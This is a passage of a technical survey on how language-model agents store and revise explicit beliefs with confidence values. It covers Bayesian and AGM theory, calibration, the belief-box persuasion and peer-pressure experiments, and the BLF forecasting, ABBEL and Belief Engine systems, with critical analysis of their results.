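# Explicit beliefs in language-model agents: stored confidence, consistency across rounds and revision under argument

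## Beliefs, confidence and rational updating

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model, gives it tools such as web search, and feeds the results into the next call. Some agents store their beliefs as a written list of claims, each with a number for how strongly the agent holds it. An agent that buys parts for a factory might store "this supplier is reliable, 0.6". Another buyer then writes that the supplier delivered late twice last month, and argues that it has taken on more orders than it can fill. The agent can leave the 0.6 alone, lower it, or delete the entry. Philosophers and computer scientists have two well-developed theories of what the agent ought to do.

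Each such entry is a belief object, which contains a proposition, a strength (the stored number) and often the evidence for and against the proposition. The agent's belief state is the set of all belief objects in the record at a given moment. The agent may revise this state after each round, which is one cycle of exchange or observation.

Storing a numerical confidence with each belief lets an agent keep alternative explanations in memory. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes an agent whose calls to a web service keep timing out. If each memory entry can hold only one conclusion, the agent records that the service failed and permanently loses the possibility that requests were temporarily limited. The scales differ between systems. *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (Bilgin, Sami and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings from 1 to 5. *Belief Engine* (2026) uses a "stance"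 between −1 and 1, and the forecasting agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) stores a probability plus a separate label of low, medium or high confidence. Probability theory applies directly only to probabilities, so a designer must define what a rating of 4 means before anyone can calculate how far it should fall after a given piece of evidence.

### Updating a credence

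Suppose the 0.6 is a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that ought to obey the laws of probability. Bayes's rule then settles what the new evidence does to it, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds on a claim with credence p are p/(1 − p), so 0.6 becomes 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The agent also needs the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Say that two late deliveries in a month are three times likelier from an unreliable supplier than from a reliable one. The likelihood ratio is 1/3, and

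new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5.

Odds of 0.5 convert to a credence of 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. The agent should now think the supplier is probably unreliable, but be far from certain.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of 0.6 are ln 1.5 = 0.41, the evidence contributes ln(1/3) = −1.10, and the sum is −0.69, which is ln 0.5 again. A second report of the same weight subtracts another 1.10 and leaves a credence of 0.14. The same evidence always shifts the log-odds by the same amount, but its effect on the credence depends on the starting point. An agent that began at 0.95 would drop only to 0.86 after the first report, so a small change does not by itself show stubbornness.

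Adding up evidence in log-odds works only when the pieces of evidence are independent. If the second complaint is the first one forwarded by a colleague, it deserves no weight, and subtracting another 1.10 would be a mistake. *Belief Engine* merges near-duplicate arguments before adding them up in log-odds.

Bayes's rule does not supply the 1/3. Somebody has to judge how probable late deliveries are under each hypothesis, and Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, get those judgements from the language model itself. They ask it for the probability of an outcome X (the prior), for the probability of some evidence E if X is true and again if X is false, and for the probability of X given E (the posterior). From the first three answers they compute the posterior that the model ought to have given:

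P\*(X|E) = P(E|X)·P(X) / [P(E|X)·P(X) + P(E|¬X)·(1 − P(X))]

With a prior of 0.6 and likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.6, the posterior is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.24), the same 0.33 as before. A model that gives those three numbers and then a posterior of 0.5 is inconsistent. The test requires no facts about the supplier, so it can also be used on moral questions and forecasts where nobody has an answer key. But it cannot detect unreasonable likelihoods.

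How much rational updating helps an agent depends on the evidence it encounters. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) compared Bayesian updating of an agent's memory with simply overwriting old information with the latest. The two methods performed equally well on three conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark of memory for long conversations, because LoCoMo rarely presents contradictory evidence from unreliable sources. Bayesian updating did clearly better on a benchmark full of contradictions and stale information, once it had a signal of how reliable each observation was. The rival buyer's complaint about the supplier resembles the evidence in this second benchmark.

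Bayesian updating, as a policy over time, is called conditionalization. After an agent learns E, and nothing stronger, its new credence in any claim is its old credence in that claim given E. This implies the martingale property, that the agent's expected future credence equals its present one. Philosophers agree less about conditionalization than about the laws that govern credences at a single moment. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, cite Richard Pettigrew's view that there are good arguments for planning to conditionalize, but no good argument that someone who fails to carry out the plan is irrational.

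### Coherence, calibration and the Brier score

Probabilities can be good in three separate ways, which people often confuse. An agent's credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. An agent with 0.6 on "this supplier is reliable" and 0.5 on "this supplier is not reliable" is incoherent whether or not the supplier is reliable. An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it holds at 0.8 are true. The third is accuracy, which the Brier score measures as the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, with a true claim coded 1 and a false one 0. Lower scores are better.

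Economists also use the Brier score as a way to pay people for honest forecasts. In the version that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, a forecaster who announces x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim turns out true and 1 − x² dollars if it turns out false. If her real credence is c, her expected payment is

c·[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − c)·(1 − x²),

whose derivative with respect to x is 2(c − x). The maximum is at x = c, so she does best by telling the truth. At a credence of 0.6, honesty earns 76 cents on average and a boast of 0.9 earns 67. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the trick fails on a language model, which cannot collect the money and might not care about it.

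Coherence, calibration and a good Brier score do not guarantee one another. If ten of twenty suppliers are reliable, an agent that gives every supplier a 0.9 probability of being reliable and 0.1 of being unreliable is coherent but badly calibrated, because only half of its 0.9 claims are true. Its Brier score is 0.41, where lower is better. An agent that gives every supplier 0.5 is coherent and calibrated and scores 0.25, but its beliefs don't help it choose a supplier. An agent that gives the ten reliable suppliers 0.9 and the ten unreliable ones 0.1 scores 0.01, but it is underconfident rather than calibrated, because all of its 0.9 claims are true.

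Incoherent credences can also score well. Credences of 0.95 in a true claim and 0.10 in its negation add up to more than 1, but their average Brier score is under 0.01. An incoherent agent can also be perfectly calibrated. Suppose it assigns 0.6 to each of ten claims, two of which are a claim and its negation. Exactly one of that pair is true, so if five of the other eight are true, six of the ten are true, which matches the agent's confidence.

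### Revision without numbers: AGM

The other classical theory makes do without degrees. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published it in 1985, and it goes by their initials. An AGM agent either accepts a claim or does not. Its beliefs form a belief set, which includes every logical consequence of its members, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out the operations on it. Expansion adds a claim and removes nothing. Contraction removes a claim, together with enough of the others that the remainder no longer implies it. Revision adds a claim and keeps the set consistent. The standard way to revise K by p, the Levi identity, is to contract by the negation of p and then expand by p:

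K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Suppose the factory's agent accepts "this supplier is reliable" and "a reliable supplier would deliver the March order on time". These premises commit it to believing that the order will arrive on time. If the order comes late, the agent has to drop at least one premise to avoid contradiction, but logic doesn't determine which. Gärdenfors proposed that beliefs have an order of epistemic entrenchment, and that the least entrenched should go first. The encyclopedia explains entrenchment by usefulness in inquiry, which differs from a stored strength, although Bilgin and colleagues describe it as how strongly a person holds a belief. For example, the agent may be surer of the amount on last week's invoice than of its general rule about suppliers, and still lose far more by giving up the rule.

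Agent designers borrow from AGM the principle of minimal change, which is to give up beliefs only when consistency requires it, and then as few as possible. How to make this principle exact has been contentious. The original theory relies on a postulate called Recovery, which states that removing a claim and then adding it back restores all the beliefs that were lost with it. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample. A woman reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that Cleopatra had any child. Later a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Under Recovery, she would again believe that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, though she has no evidence for this.

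Many theorists therefore work with belief bases, which are finite lists of the claims an agent holds directly, rather than by inference from other claims. Recovery fails for belief bases, and a postulate called Relevance replaces it. Relevance allows a belief to be removed only if it helps the others imply the claim being given up. Programmers have another reason to prefer bases, since a logically closed set is infinite and exact AGM revision is intractable in the worst case (Almeida and Casals, 2026, *From Doyle to AGM*).

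Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, takes this approach in Kumiho, a commercial memory system. When "client prefers warm tones" changes to "client now prefers cool tones", Kumiho writes a new version that supersedes the old one, which it hides from ordinary retrieval. It then follows stored links to the conclusions that depended on the old version. Park rejects Recovery and proves that the design satisfies Relevance and the basic revision postulates. The proofs hold for a deliberately simple logic of stored statements and do not guarantee that a language model has turned a conversation into the right statements.

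Links between beliefs are useful even in an agent that uses probabilities. If the agent lowers its confidence that a supplier is reliable to 0.33, its 0.9 confidence that the next delivery will arrive on Friday stays the same unless the record links the two beliefs. A confidence score alone also does not record why it changed. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) criticizes Hindsight, an earlier memory system that attaches a changing confidence score to each opinion, because the system cannot reconstruct why a score dropped.

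AGM is weakest when an agent meets a counterargument, because its Success postulate requires the agent to accept all new information. This works for a database corrected by its owner, but not for an agent in a debate, where anyone can assert anything. Logicians have responded with operations that can reject new information, for example by accepting it only when it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts. Bayes's rule does not need this change, because a poor argument has a likelihood ratio near 1 and barely moves the credence. AGM is also hard to apply to language models in particular, because, as *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) observes, an agent's beliefs may be spread across explicit memory, retrieved text, running summaries and the model's parameters, and only some of these are sentences that AGM contraction could remove.

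### Three numbers for one belief

A reported figure for an agent's confidence that the supplier is reliable could be the strength stored in the agent's record, the confidence the model states when asked, or a value a researcher has derived from the model's output probabilities or internal activations, and these may differ.

The recorded strength of a belief is text or data that anyone can read. In some agents, the model writes it. Bilgin and colleagues include the record in the prompt and have the model rate its belief again at set intervals, such as the end of every round. In other agents, program code computes it. In *Belief Engine*, one component extracts arguments from a message, another scores them, and a fixed formula then calculates the stance. This formula will make the record orderly however the model reasons.

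Researchers measure a model's stated confidence by asking the model how confident it is. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of asking a model how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*; if it answers 75%, the experimenter records 0.75. Atwell and colleagues ask for a percentage directly, ask how many times out of ten the model would call the claim true, or repeat the direct question several times with some randomness in the output. If the prompt includes an agent's record with a stored confidence of 0.6, the model may simply copy that number, so agreement between the stored and stated confidence doesn't confirm either.

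Researchers can estimate a language model's confidence from its output probabilities, without asking the model to describe itself. The model produces text by computing the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. A researcher can therefore present "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and read off the probability of "True". Another method is to ask the same open question many times and count the answers. Keeling and Street explain that if the model names Fincher in 95 runs out of 100, researchers usually infer a confidence of about 95%. If it names him in 40 and splits the rest between Quentin Tarantino and Sofia Coppola, they infer about 40%. Both methods measure the distribution of the model's answers, and rephrasing the question can shift that distribution even though the film's director stays the same.

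Researchers use probes to examine a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes a sentence. A probe is a small separate model that receives some of these activations, but not the sentence itself, and outputs either a true-or-false judgment or a degree of confidence. Researchers train it on sentences they know to be true or false, or train it to give coherent answers across related sentences.

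### Whether the model believes anything

Most experimenters use "belief" in a thin sense. Bilgin and colleagues mean the contents of the record. Atwell and colleagues mean the probability estimates they elicit, which they treat as "behavioral commitments" without assuming anything about inner states. Under either definition, researchers can test whether an agent's numbers obey Bayes's rule without deciding whether a language model has a mind.

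Herrmann and Levinstein propose a more demanding account, with four standards, each a matter of degree, for an internal representation to count as belief-like. Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on matters where the model ought to know the answer, since true beliefs are supposed to explain the model's success. Coherence requires it to follow the laws of probability and to treat rephrasings alike, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Uniformity requires it to encode truth the same way across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. Use requires the model to draw on the representation to produce its output. Researchers can test for use by altering the activations. If switching a statement's internal marker from true to false makes the model's answers worse, the model was using the marker.

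Herrmann and Levinstein ask for all of these conditions together because probes that meet only one have failed badly. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone and got impressive results on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Training for coherence alone proved just as fragile, since "true", "true and easy to verify online" and "believed by most Westerners" can all behave coherently, and a probe may have been tracking any of them. Work by Marks and Tegmark also provides weak evidence against uniformity, since the direction that encodes truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how beliefs should fit together over time, partly because the models of 2024 carried no memory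 from one conversation to the next. That question is harder to put off for an agent whose stored record does carry over.

Some critics think that looking for beliefs in language models is a mistake, because all a language model does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it manages to do it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in many domains. This argument shows only that such a system could have beliefs. Keeling and Street similarly conclude that it is plausible that language models have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They add that even if models have credences, existing techniques may not find them, so the claims scientists make about models' credences could be generally false. Good calibration would not settle the matter, since a model could achieve it by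 imitating the way a well-calibrated person talks.

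## Agents that rewrite their own belief strengths

The simplest way to give an agent a belief state is to put its beliefs, each with a numerical strength, in the prompt and let the language model revise the numbers. The model reads the old strength along with the latest argument or search result, and writes a new strength as ordinary text. It can take into account anything it can read, including considerations the designer didn't foresee. But no program checks that the strength changes in the right direction or by a sensible amount.

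### The belief box

Bilgin and colleagues call such a record a belief box. Its strengths run from 1 to 5, and 0 means the proposition isn't in the box. Each agent also has an open-mindedness level from 1 to 5, and the prompt explains both scales in words. At strength 5 the agent is deeply committed and keeps up "a firm defense" of its belief, while at strength 1 it takes a position tentatively and doesn't mind whether others agree. These descriptions are mostly about how hard to argue. A barrister can argue hard for a claim she thinks is 60% likely, so a strength of 4 doesn't correspond to a particular credence.

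The researchers describe belief revision with an equation:

v′ = v + λa

Here v is the list of current strengths, a is the force with which an argument pushes each of them up or down, and λ is the agent's open-mindedness, between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent holds the belief "this supplier is reliable" with a strength of 4 and meets an argument with a force of −3. If λ is 0.5, the new strength is 2.5. If λ is 0, no argument can change it. The equation resembles Bayesian updating in log-odds, which also adds up evidence, but λ scales good and bad arguments by the same factor. The equation also ignores the ends of the scale, so an argument with a force of 2 would take a fully open-minded agent from 5 to 7.

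The researchers don't compute this equation or assign a number to *a*, and the prompt describes open-mindedness in a sentence. The model reads the debate so far and gives a rating, which the researchers treat as the model's prediction of the equation's result.

Bilgin and colleagues also trained small models to predict these ratings from what the agents had said. The best, a support vector machine, used word frequencies to predict the change in a rating, and its final ratings were off by 0.63 points on average. A fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters predicted the new rating directly and was off by 0.89. They conclude that such models can capture how beliefs update. But they didn't compare the models with a rule that always predicts no change, which might do well because agents often kept their ratings through the early rounds. The training data also came from debates in which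 every agent had an open-mindedness of 5, so the exercise couldn't test the role of λ.

### Open-mindedness and persuasion

The experiments used Llama-3.3 with 70 billion parameters, Phi-4 with 14 billion, and GPT-4o-mini, all released in 2024. All agents in a debate ran on the same model. The researchers drew 100 questions at random from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on subjects from chemistry to law. They also used Aporia, a dataset of 46 cases in professional ethics, each with a scenario, a rule, and the winning and losing arguments from a debate about whether the rule applies. In one case, an insurance professional sells someone a policy, and the rule forbids misconduct in bad faith. The winning side argued that selling policies is simply the job. Bilgin and colleagues call a belief "aligned" if it matches the winning side and "misaligned" if it matches the losing side.

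They first tested whether the open-mindedness setting affects how often agents change their stance. They gave an agent one side's argument on an Aporia case, showed it the other side's, and asked whether it changed its stance, yes or no. All three models changed more often at higher settings, although GPT-4o-mini seldom did so at any level. This is mostly evidence that the models follow instructions, since the description of level 5 reads, "You accept an opposing argument and change your stance." Higher settings made agents more likely to switch from the winning argument to the losing one, as well as the reverse. Open-mindedness in the ordinary sense would make them more responsive to good arguments in particular.

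The five levels also form an uneven scale. On a standard personality questionnaire, Llama-3.3's score for open-mindedness rose from 30 out of 100 at level 1 to 77 at level 3, then fell to 71 at level 5. Phi-4's score rose steadily from 3 to 56.

The persuasion experiment paired two agents for four rounds on each Aporia case. The target held the misaligned belief at strength 5 and had the highest open-mindedness. The persuader had the lowest open-mindedness and was always assigned to argue for the aligned belief. The persuader's own belief box varied, containing the aligned belief at strength 1 or 5, the misaligned belief at strength 1 or 5, or neither. Persuaders with the aligned belief at 5 lowered the target's rating more than those with it at 1, on all three models. Persuaders with the misaligned belief were less persuasive when they held it at 5 than at 1, except on Phi-4, where they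 were slightly more persuasive.

Bilgin and colleagues take this as evidence that agents argue better for what they believe. Conflicting instructions could also explain the result. The persuader is instructed to defend its beliefs and, a few lines later in the prompt, to move the other agent towards the aligned belief. These instructions conflict if the box contains the misaligned belief, and a higher strength makes the conflict worse. If the box contains the aligned belief, the instructions agree, and strength 5 adds a request for passion. Persuaders with an empty box face no conflict, so their results should help decide between the two explanations, but those results were inconsistent. They persuaded less well than persuaders holding either belief at strength 1 with Llama-3.3, but better with Phi-4.

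### Peer pressure

In the last set of debates, one agent began with the correct or aligned belief at strength 5 and faced one to four opponents who all argued for the same wrong answer. All agents had an open-mindedness of 5. The researchers ran four rounds per debate, repeated each debate five times, and counted how often the lone agent changed its belief.

| Dataset and number of opponents | Llama-3.3 | Phi-4 | GPT-4o-mini |
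|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1 opponent | 18.4% | 18.0% | 3.2% |
| MMLU, 3 opponents | 15.0% | 15.4% | 0.6% |
| Aporia, 1 opponent | 15.2% | 35.2% | 0% |
| Aporia, 2 opponents | 9.1% | 31.3% | 0% |
| Aporia, 3 opponents | 10.9% | 40.9% | 0% |
| Aporia, 4 opponents | 8.3% | 47.0% | 0.8% |

On MMLU, every model changed its position less often against three opponents than against one. The decline was statistically significant for Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini. On Aporia, Llama-3.3 also changed its position less often when it faced more opponents. Only Phi-4 on Aporia showed what most people would call peer pressure, changing its position more often when it faced more opponents. GPT-4o-mini also had a statistically significant positive correlation on Aporia, but it depends on roughly two of 230 debates.

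Bilgin and colleagues nevertheless report that the data support their peer-pressure hypothesis. Their hypothesis is that the lone agent will move to match the group and that the amount of change "depends on" the size of the group, so a negative relationship with group size also fits it. The data don't support the stronger claim that larger groups exert more pressure.

Three opponents might not move a rational agent much more than one would. The opponents all run on the same model and defend the same answer, so the second and third add little independent evidence. That would explain a flat result but not a decline. The experiment also has no condition without opponents, so it doesn't show how often the lone agent would have changed its answer anyway.

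The prompts make these rates hard to interpret as well. They instruct an agent with a belief strength of 5 to defend its position firmly, and an agent with an open-mindedness of 5 to give way to an opposing argument. The lone agent had both instructions, so the change rates of 0% to 47% may mainly measure which one each model follows more closely.

### A belief record for forecasting

A stored probability has a clearer meaning in forecasting, because it can later be scored against the outcome. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes Kevin Murphy's Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), an agent that answers yes-or-no questions about the future. BLF stores its belief in JSON, a text format that software can read, with named fields for the probability, a confidence label, the key evidence on each side and open questions to investigate next.

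Partway through a question about NextEra Energy's share price, for example, the record listed two points in favour of a rise: stocks generally go up over time, and the trend since August was positive. The points against were a statistical estimate of 0.41 and a flat or falling price over the last ten days of October. The open questions were about the dates of earnings reports and dividends, and about any major news. The agent can turn such questions into search queries, which it couldn't do with a bare probability.

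The loop works as follows.

1. The model reads the question, the date of the forecast, any market price for the event, and the history of the run so far.
2. In a single response, it writes an updated belief record, explains why the probability changed, and chooses one action, such as a web search, opening a page or submitting a forecast.
3. Ordinary code carries out the action and tries to remove any information from after the forecast date.
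4. The code adds the record, the action and the result to the history, and the model starts again at the first step.

The run ends when the model submits a forecast or reaches a limit of ten steps. Murphy runs each question five times and averages the forecasts. He uses the word "Bayesian" loosely. The old record serves as the prior and the new one as the posterior, but the model never outputs a likelihood, and he warns that its probabilities may not satisfy the consistency conditions of real Bayesian inference.

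In one of his traces, an agent had to forecast whether the reference site WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025. The agent started at 0.50 and dropped to 0.05 after a first search, reasoning that attempts to rename places usually fail. It then rose to 0.65 after considering President Trump's executive order and Google Maps' label change, and stayed there through seven more steps of inconclusive searching. But it submitted a forecast of 0.28, reasoning that WorldAtlas uses static map images that take years to update. The site did not display the name before the deadline.

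Raising the belief's strength from 0.05 to 0.65 multiplies its odds by 35. That is justified only if the order and Google's change were 35 times more likely if WorldAtlas was about to follow than if it wasn't. They may have been, but the agent never had to commit to that judgement.

The final drop is stranger from a Bayesian point of view, because no new search result prompted it. Murphy attributes it to the model combining two concerns already latent in its evidence: the page's address looked like that of an old static page, and the site's own maps needed editing by hand. An ideal Bayesian would see what its evidence implies immediately and have no reason to revise later, but a language model may not notice until several steps after reading it. The late revision made the forecast much better. A forecast of 0.28 has a Brier score of 0.08 here, while the average of the five trials, 0.57, has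 a Brier score of 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 0.5. Forbidding the model to revise without new evidence would have made this forecast less accurate, although the record would have been more orderly.

### Whether the record improves forecasts

Murphy measures accuracy with the Brier Index, which rescales the mean Brier score so that higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(mean Brier score))

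A perfect forecaster scores 100, one who always says 0.5 scores 50, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 0. His test set is 400 questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, with forecast dates in October and November 2025. Half came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the other half asked whether a quantity such as a share price, an interest rate or the temperature at a French weather station would rise. All the outcomes were known when he ran the test, so he filtered search results by date. A second model audited the results that got through and flagged 1.5% of them.

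He ran the agent with and without the belief record to find out what the record contributes. Both versions had the same tools and the full history. The overall scores below weight the two halves of the test set equally.

| Model | Market questions, no record | Change with record | Overall, no record | Change with record (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.87 | +5.34 | 70.16 | +3.00 (1.95 to 4.25) |
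| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.07 | +4.06 | 70.26 | +1.99 (1.12 to 3.02) |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.41 | −0.62 | 71.18 | −0.42 (−0.86 to 0.002) |

The record helped both Gemini models but gave GPT-5.4 no clear gain. Nearly all of the improvement came from market questions. The other questions had less room for improvement because share prices are close to unpredictable and BLF answers temperature questions with a statistical model instead of the language model's reasoning.

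For the market questions, the prompt includes the market price, and repeating that price scores 81.5. Without the record, research led all three models to forecasts that scored lower than this. With the record, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose to 84.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to 83.1, while GPT-5.4 stayed below the market. About half or more of the Gemini models' gain therefore came from catching up with the market price. In a separate comparison with other forecasting systems, the full agent beat the market price on these questions by 2.3 points, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. Its overall score of 73.3 clearly beat the 69.9 of a baseline that used market prices and historical frequencies without a language model. None of the three rival agents clearly beat that baseline.

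It is less clear why the record helps. Murphy suggests that its structure has a modest stabilizing effect. He found that on market questions, the standard deviation across five trials of the same question fell with the record from 0.094 to 0.030 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.105 to 0.032 for Gemini 3 Flash, but rose slightly for GPT-5.4.

However, steadier forecasts can't by themselves explain most of the improvement. Murphy averages five trials, so random variation between them adds only a fifth of its variance to the Brier score. A spread of 0.094 adds about 0.002, or around 0.01 at most if a few questions account for most of the spread. Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score on market questions improved by 0.02, from about 0.045 to 0.025. Its forecasts must also have been better on average, perhaps because the record led to better searches, a possibility Murphy raises but could not test.

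Besides the record, the two versions also differ in their instructions. The full agent's prompt includes instructions to start from a base rate (how often events of this kind happen) and to consider how recent and authoritative the sources are. The prompt without the record includes neither instruction. Good forecasters do both, and either practice might keep a model close to the market price.

Failed runs may matter too. In earlier experiments with another model, Kimi K2.5, only 6.2% of market runs without the record ended in a submitted forecast, compared with 82.4% of runs with it. A failed run without the record counted as a forecast of 0.5, whereas an agent with a record could fall back on its latest probability. Murphy left out the Kimi results because they don't separate better forecasting from recovery from failure. If some of the Gemini runs failed in the same way, that would have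 produced the same wide disagreement between trials and the same poor scores on questions where the answer is usually no.

If the record is a good summary, the agent should not need the older history. Murphy tested this on 100 new questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro, comparing the usual agent with one that was given only the original question, its latest record and the latest search result. On the 92 questions for which every run finished, the agent with the shorter memory scored 75.12 and the usual one 72.72. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.17 to 4.36, so the test was inconclusive, but it gave no sign that discarding the history does harm. The agent with the shorter memory also submitted more of its 200 forecasts, 199 against 191.

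### Giving the arithmetic to Bayes's rule

If the model's updates are not really Bayesian, an obvious remedy is to have the model judge the evidence and let code do the arithmetic. Murphy tried this on 80 of the questions. For each search result, he asked Gemini 3 Flash to suppose that the answer was yes and rate from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be of such a world. In a separate call, he asked the same question supposing that the answer was no. The two ratings give each piece of evidence a weight,

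w = ln[(yes rating + 0.5) / (no rating + 0.5)],

and the agent's final belief follows from adding up the weights:

final log-odds = prior log-odds + α × (sum of the weights).

The 0.5 prevents a rating of zero from producing an infinite weight. The factor α allows for overlap between search results, since the evidence they share would otherwise count several times. If a result gets 8 for yes and 4 for no, w is ln(8.5/4.5), or 0.64. With α at 1, a belief of 0.50 would rise to 0.65. With α at 0.35, which worked best for the most accurate version, the belief would rise only to 0.56.

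Murphy tried eight versions, which differed in how much earlier evidence the model saw and whether it read the raw search results or a summary. The best scored 65.73 on the Brier Index, compared with 70.38 for BLF's own updates on the same evidence and 63.08 for the prior alone (the market price, or 0.5 where there was none). In one version the best α was 0, meaning the ratings were so uninformative that forecasts were best without them. The explicit method did worse than BLF even though Murphy chose each α by its performance on these same questions, which gave it an advantage.

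Every method processed the same sequence of search results, so the comparison separates updating from searching. It suggests that Gemini's direct revisions made better use of the evidence than these ratings did. This isn't evidence against Bayes's rule, because the rule's output can be no better than the likelihoods put into it, and a typicality rating is only a rough substitute for a likelihood. An article about a candidate's campaign may be entirely typical whether she wins or loses, and a whole number from 0 to 10 may not capture the small difference in likelihood. Asking the model directly for the log-likelihood ratio worked even less well and often gave weights with the wrong sign.

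The replay also limited the explicit method. BLF had already chosen the searches based on its own beliefs, so the explicit method could not look for the evidence that would have been most useful given its beliefs. Eighty questions are also few for such a comparison, and Murphy gives only point estimates. The result is a warning about agents that apply fixed update rules but rely on a model to supply the weights.

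### Acting from the record alone

The belief box agent sees the whole conversation as well as its belief record, and BLF normally rereads its entire search history, so either model could ignore its record and work everything out afresh. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by withholding the full history. It calls the model twice at each step. In the first call, the model reads its old belief record, its last action and the result, and writes a new record. In the second, it chooses an action from the task instructions and the new record alone. The record is ordinary prose and needn't contain numbers. In Wordle, where players guess a hidden five-letter word, it might contain a list of excluded letters and a note that A is in position 3.

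A classical result in control theory shows that an agent can act optimally without its full history if it keeps a correct posterior over the hidden state. Lidayan and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on five tasks, including Wordle, Twenty Questions and diagnosing a customer's faulty device. The models' records were not correct posteriors, and success fell in many settings compared with the same models given the full history, by up to 50% for V3, 58% for R1 and 17% for Gemini.

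A game of Mastermind shows how one bad update can cause later errors. The hidden code was 4518, and DeepSeek R1 had correctly narrowed down the possibilities before guessing 4517. The feedback was that three digits were exactly right and the fourth was not in the code. Three codes on R1's list fitted: 4518, 4527 and 4537. But R1's reasoning referred to feedback on an earlier guess that it had never made, and it concluded from this that the last digit must be 7. It therefore kept only 4527 and 4537 in its new record. R1 could not see the game's history to check its reasoning, so every later step relied on the false memory until further feedback contradicted it, and the agent lost turns.

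The restriction did save memory. By step 20, the records averaged 21% of the length of the full history for V3, 27% for R1 and 52% for Gemini. When R1 had both the record and the history, it often ignored the record and reconstructed its view from the raw events, so even a correct, up-to-date belief in the prompt can go unused.

Training reduced the loss in performance caused by the restriction. Lidayan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Rewarding only success at the task left a performance gap in two of the three environments, so they added "belief grading", a separate reward for each record. In a game of guessing a three-character lock combination, a record earned this reward only if it matched the characters still possible at each position, which software can compute exactly. The model trained with belief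 grading averaged 9.0 wrong guesses, compared with 10.8 for the model trained without it and 9.7 for a trained model with the full history. The belief-graded model used about 40% as much memory as the full-history model.

On a task that required answering up to 16 questions by searching a database, the trained agent, without any grading, did about as well as the full-history version. Adding a penalty for long records cut its memory use to less than a tenth of the full-history version's, with little effect on its answers.

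Most tasks have no exact answer key for beliefs, so the researchers tested a different reward on a programming task. In this task, the agent questions a simulated user before writing code, and the researchers rewarded records from which the model could reconstruct the user's latest reply. The resulting code passed 47.9% of tests, compared with 45.5% without grading and 51.9% with the full history. This reward encourages the model to keep information but does not measure whether the model drew the right conclusion from it.

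## Agents whose belief strengths are computed by a fixed rule

In Murphy's side experiment with typicality ratings, the model judged the evidence and code added up the weights. Some agents always work this way. A language model reads each message, picks out the evidence and usually rates it, then a formula outside the model sets the strength of the belief. The same ratings always produce the same number, so anyone with the record can recompute it. But the formula can't correct bad ratings, and designers disagree widely about how much one piece of evidence should count.

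### From a message to a stance

*Belief Engine* presents a system of the same name for simulating debates. Each agent has a stance between −1 and 1 on a single proposition, such as "We should introduce compulsory voting". The engine handles every incoming message in five steps.

1. A language model separate from the debater splits the message into standalone claims and labels each one as supporting or opposing the proposition. Anecdotes and rhetorical questions count as arguments too.
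2. A scorer gives each claim a strength between 0 and 1. The scorer is either the language model or a small classifier trained on arguments whose quality people had rated.
3. Code compares the claim with the stored claims on the same side, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. If the closest match is too similar, only the stronger of the two stays active. The other goes into an archive, where researchers can still read it.
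4. A formula computes the stance from the active claims.
5. The debater model writes a reply. Its prompt contains an instruction that matches the stance, the recent dialogue, and the strongest active arguments from each side, in proportion to how many each side has in memory.

The formula in the fourth step is

L = Σ pᵢ ln(1 + sᵢgᵢ)

S = 2σ(L) − 1

Here pᵢ is +1 for a supporting argument and −1 for an opposing one, and sᵢ is the argument's strength. The weight gᵢ is the agent's anchoring, a, for arguments the agent started with, and its uptake, u, for arguments that came up later. The function σ(L) = 1/(1 + e^(−L)) turns log-odds into a probability, so a stance of 0 corresponds to a credence of 0.5.

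Suppose a simulated buyer starts with three arguments that a supplier is reliable, each with a strength of 0.8, and has an anchoring of 0.7. Each argument contributes ln 1.56, or 0.445, for a total of 1.33 and a stance of 0.58. The buyer then hears two opposing arguments, each with a strength of 0.9, and has an uptake of 0.4. Each subtracts ln 1.36, or 0.307, so the total falls to 0.72 and the stance to 0.34. The buyer's credence that the supplier is reliable falls from 0.79 to 0.67.

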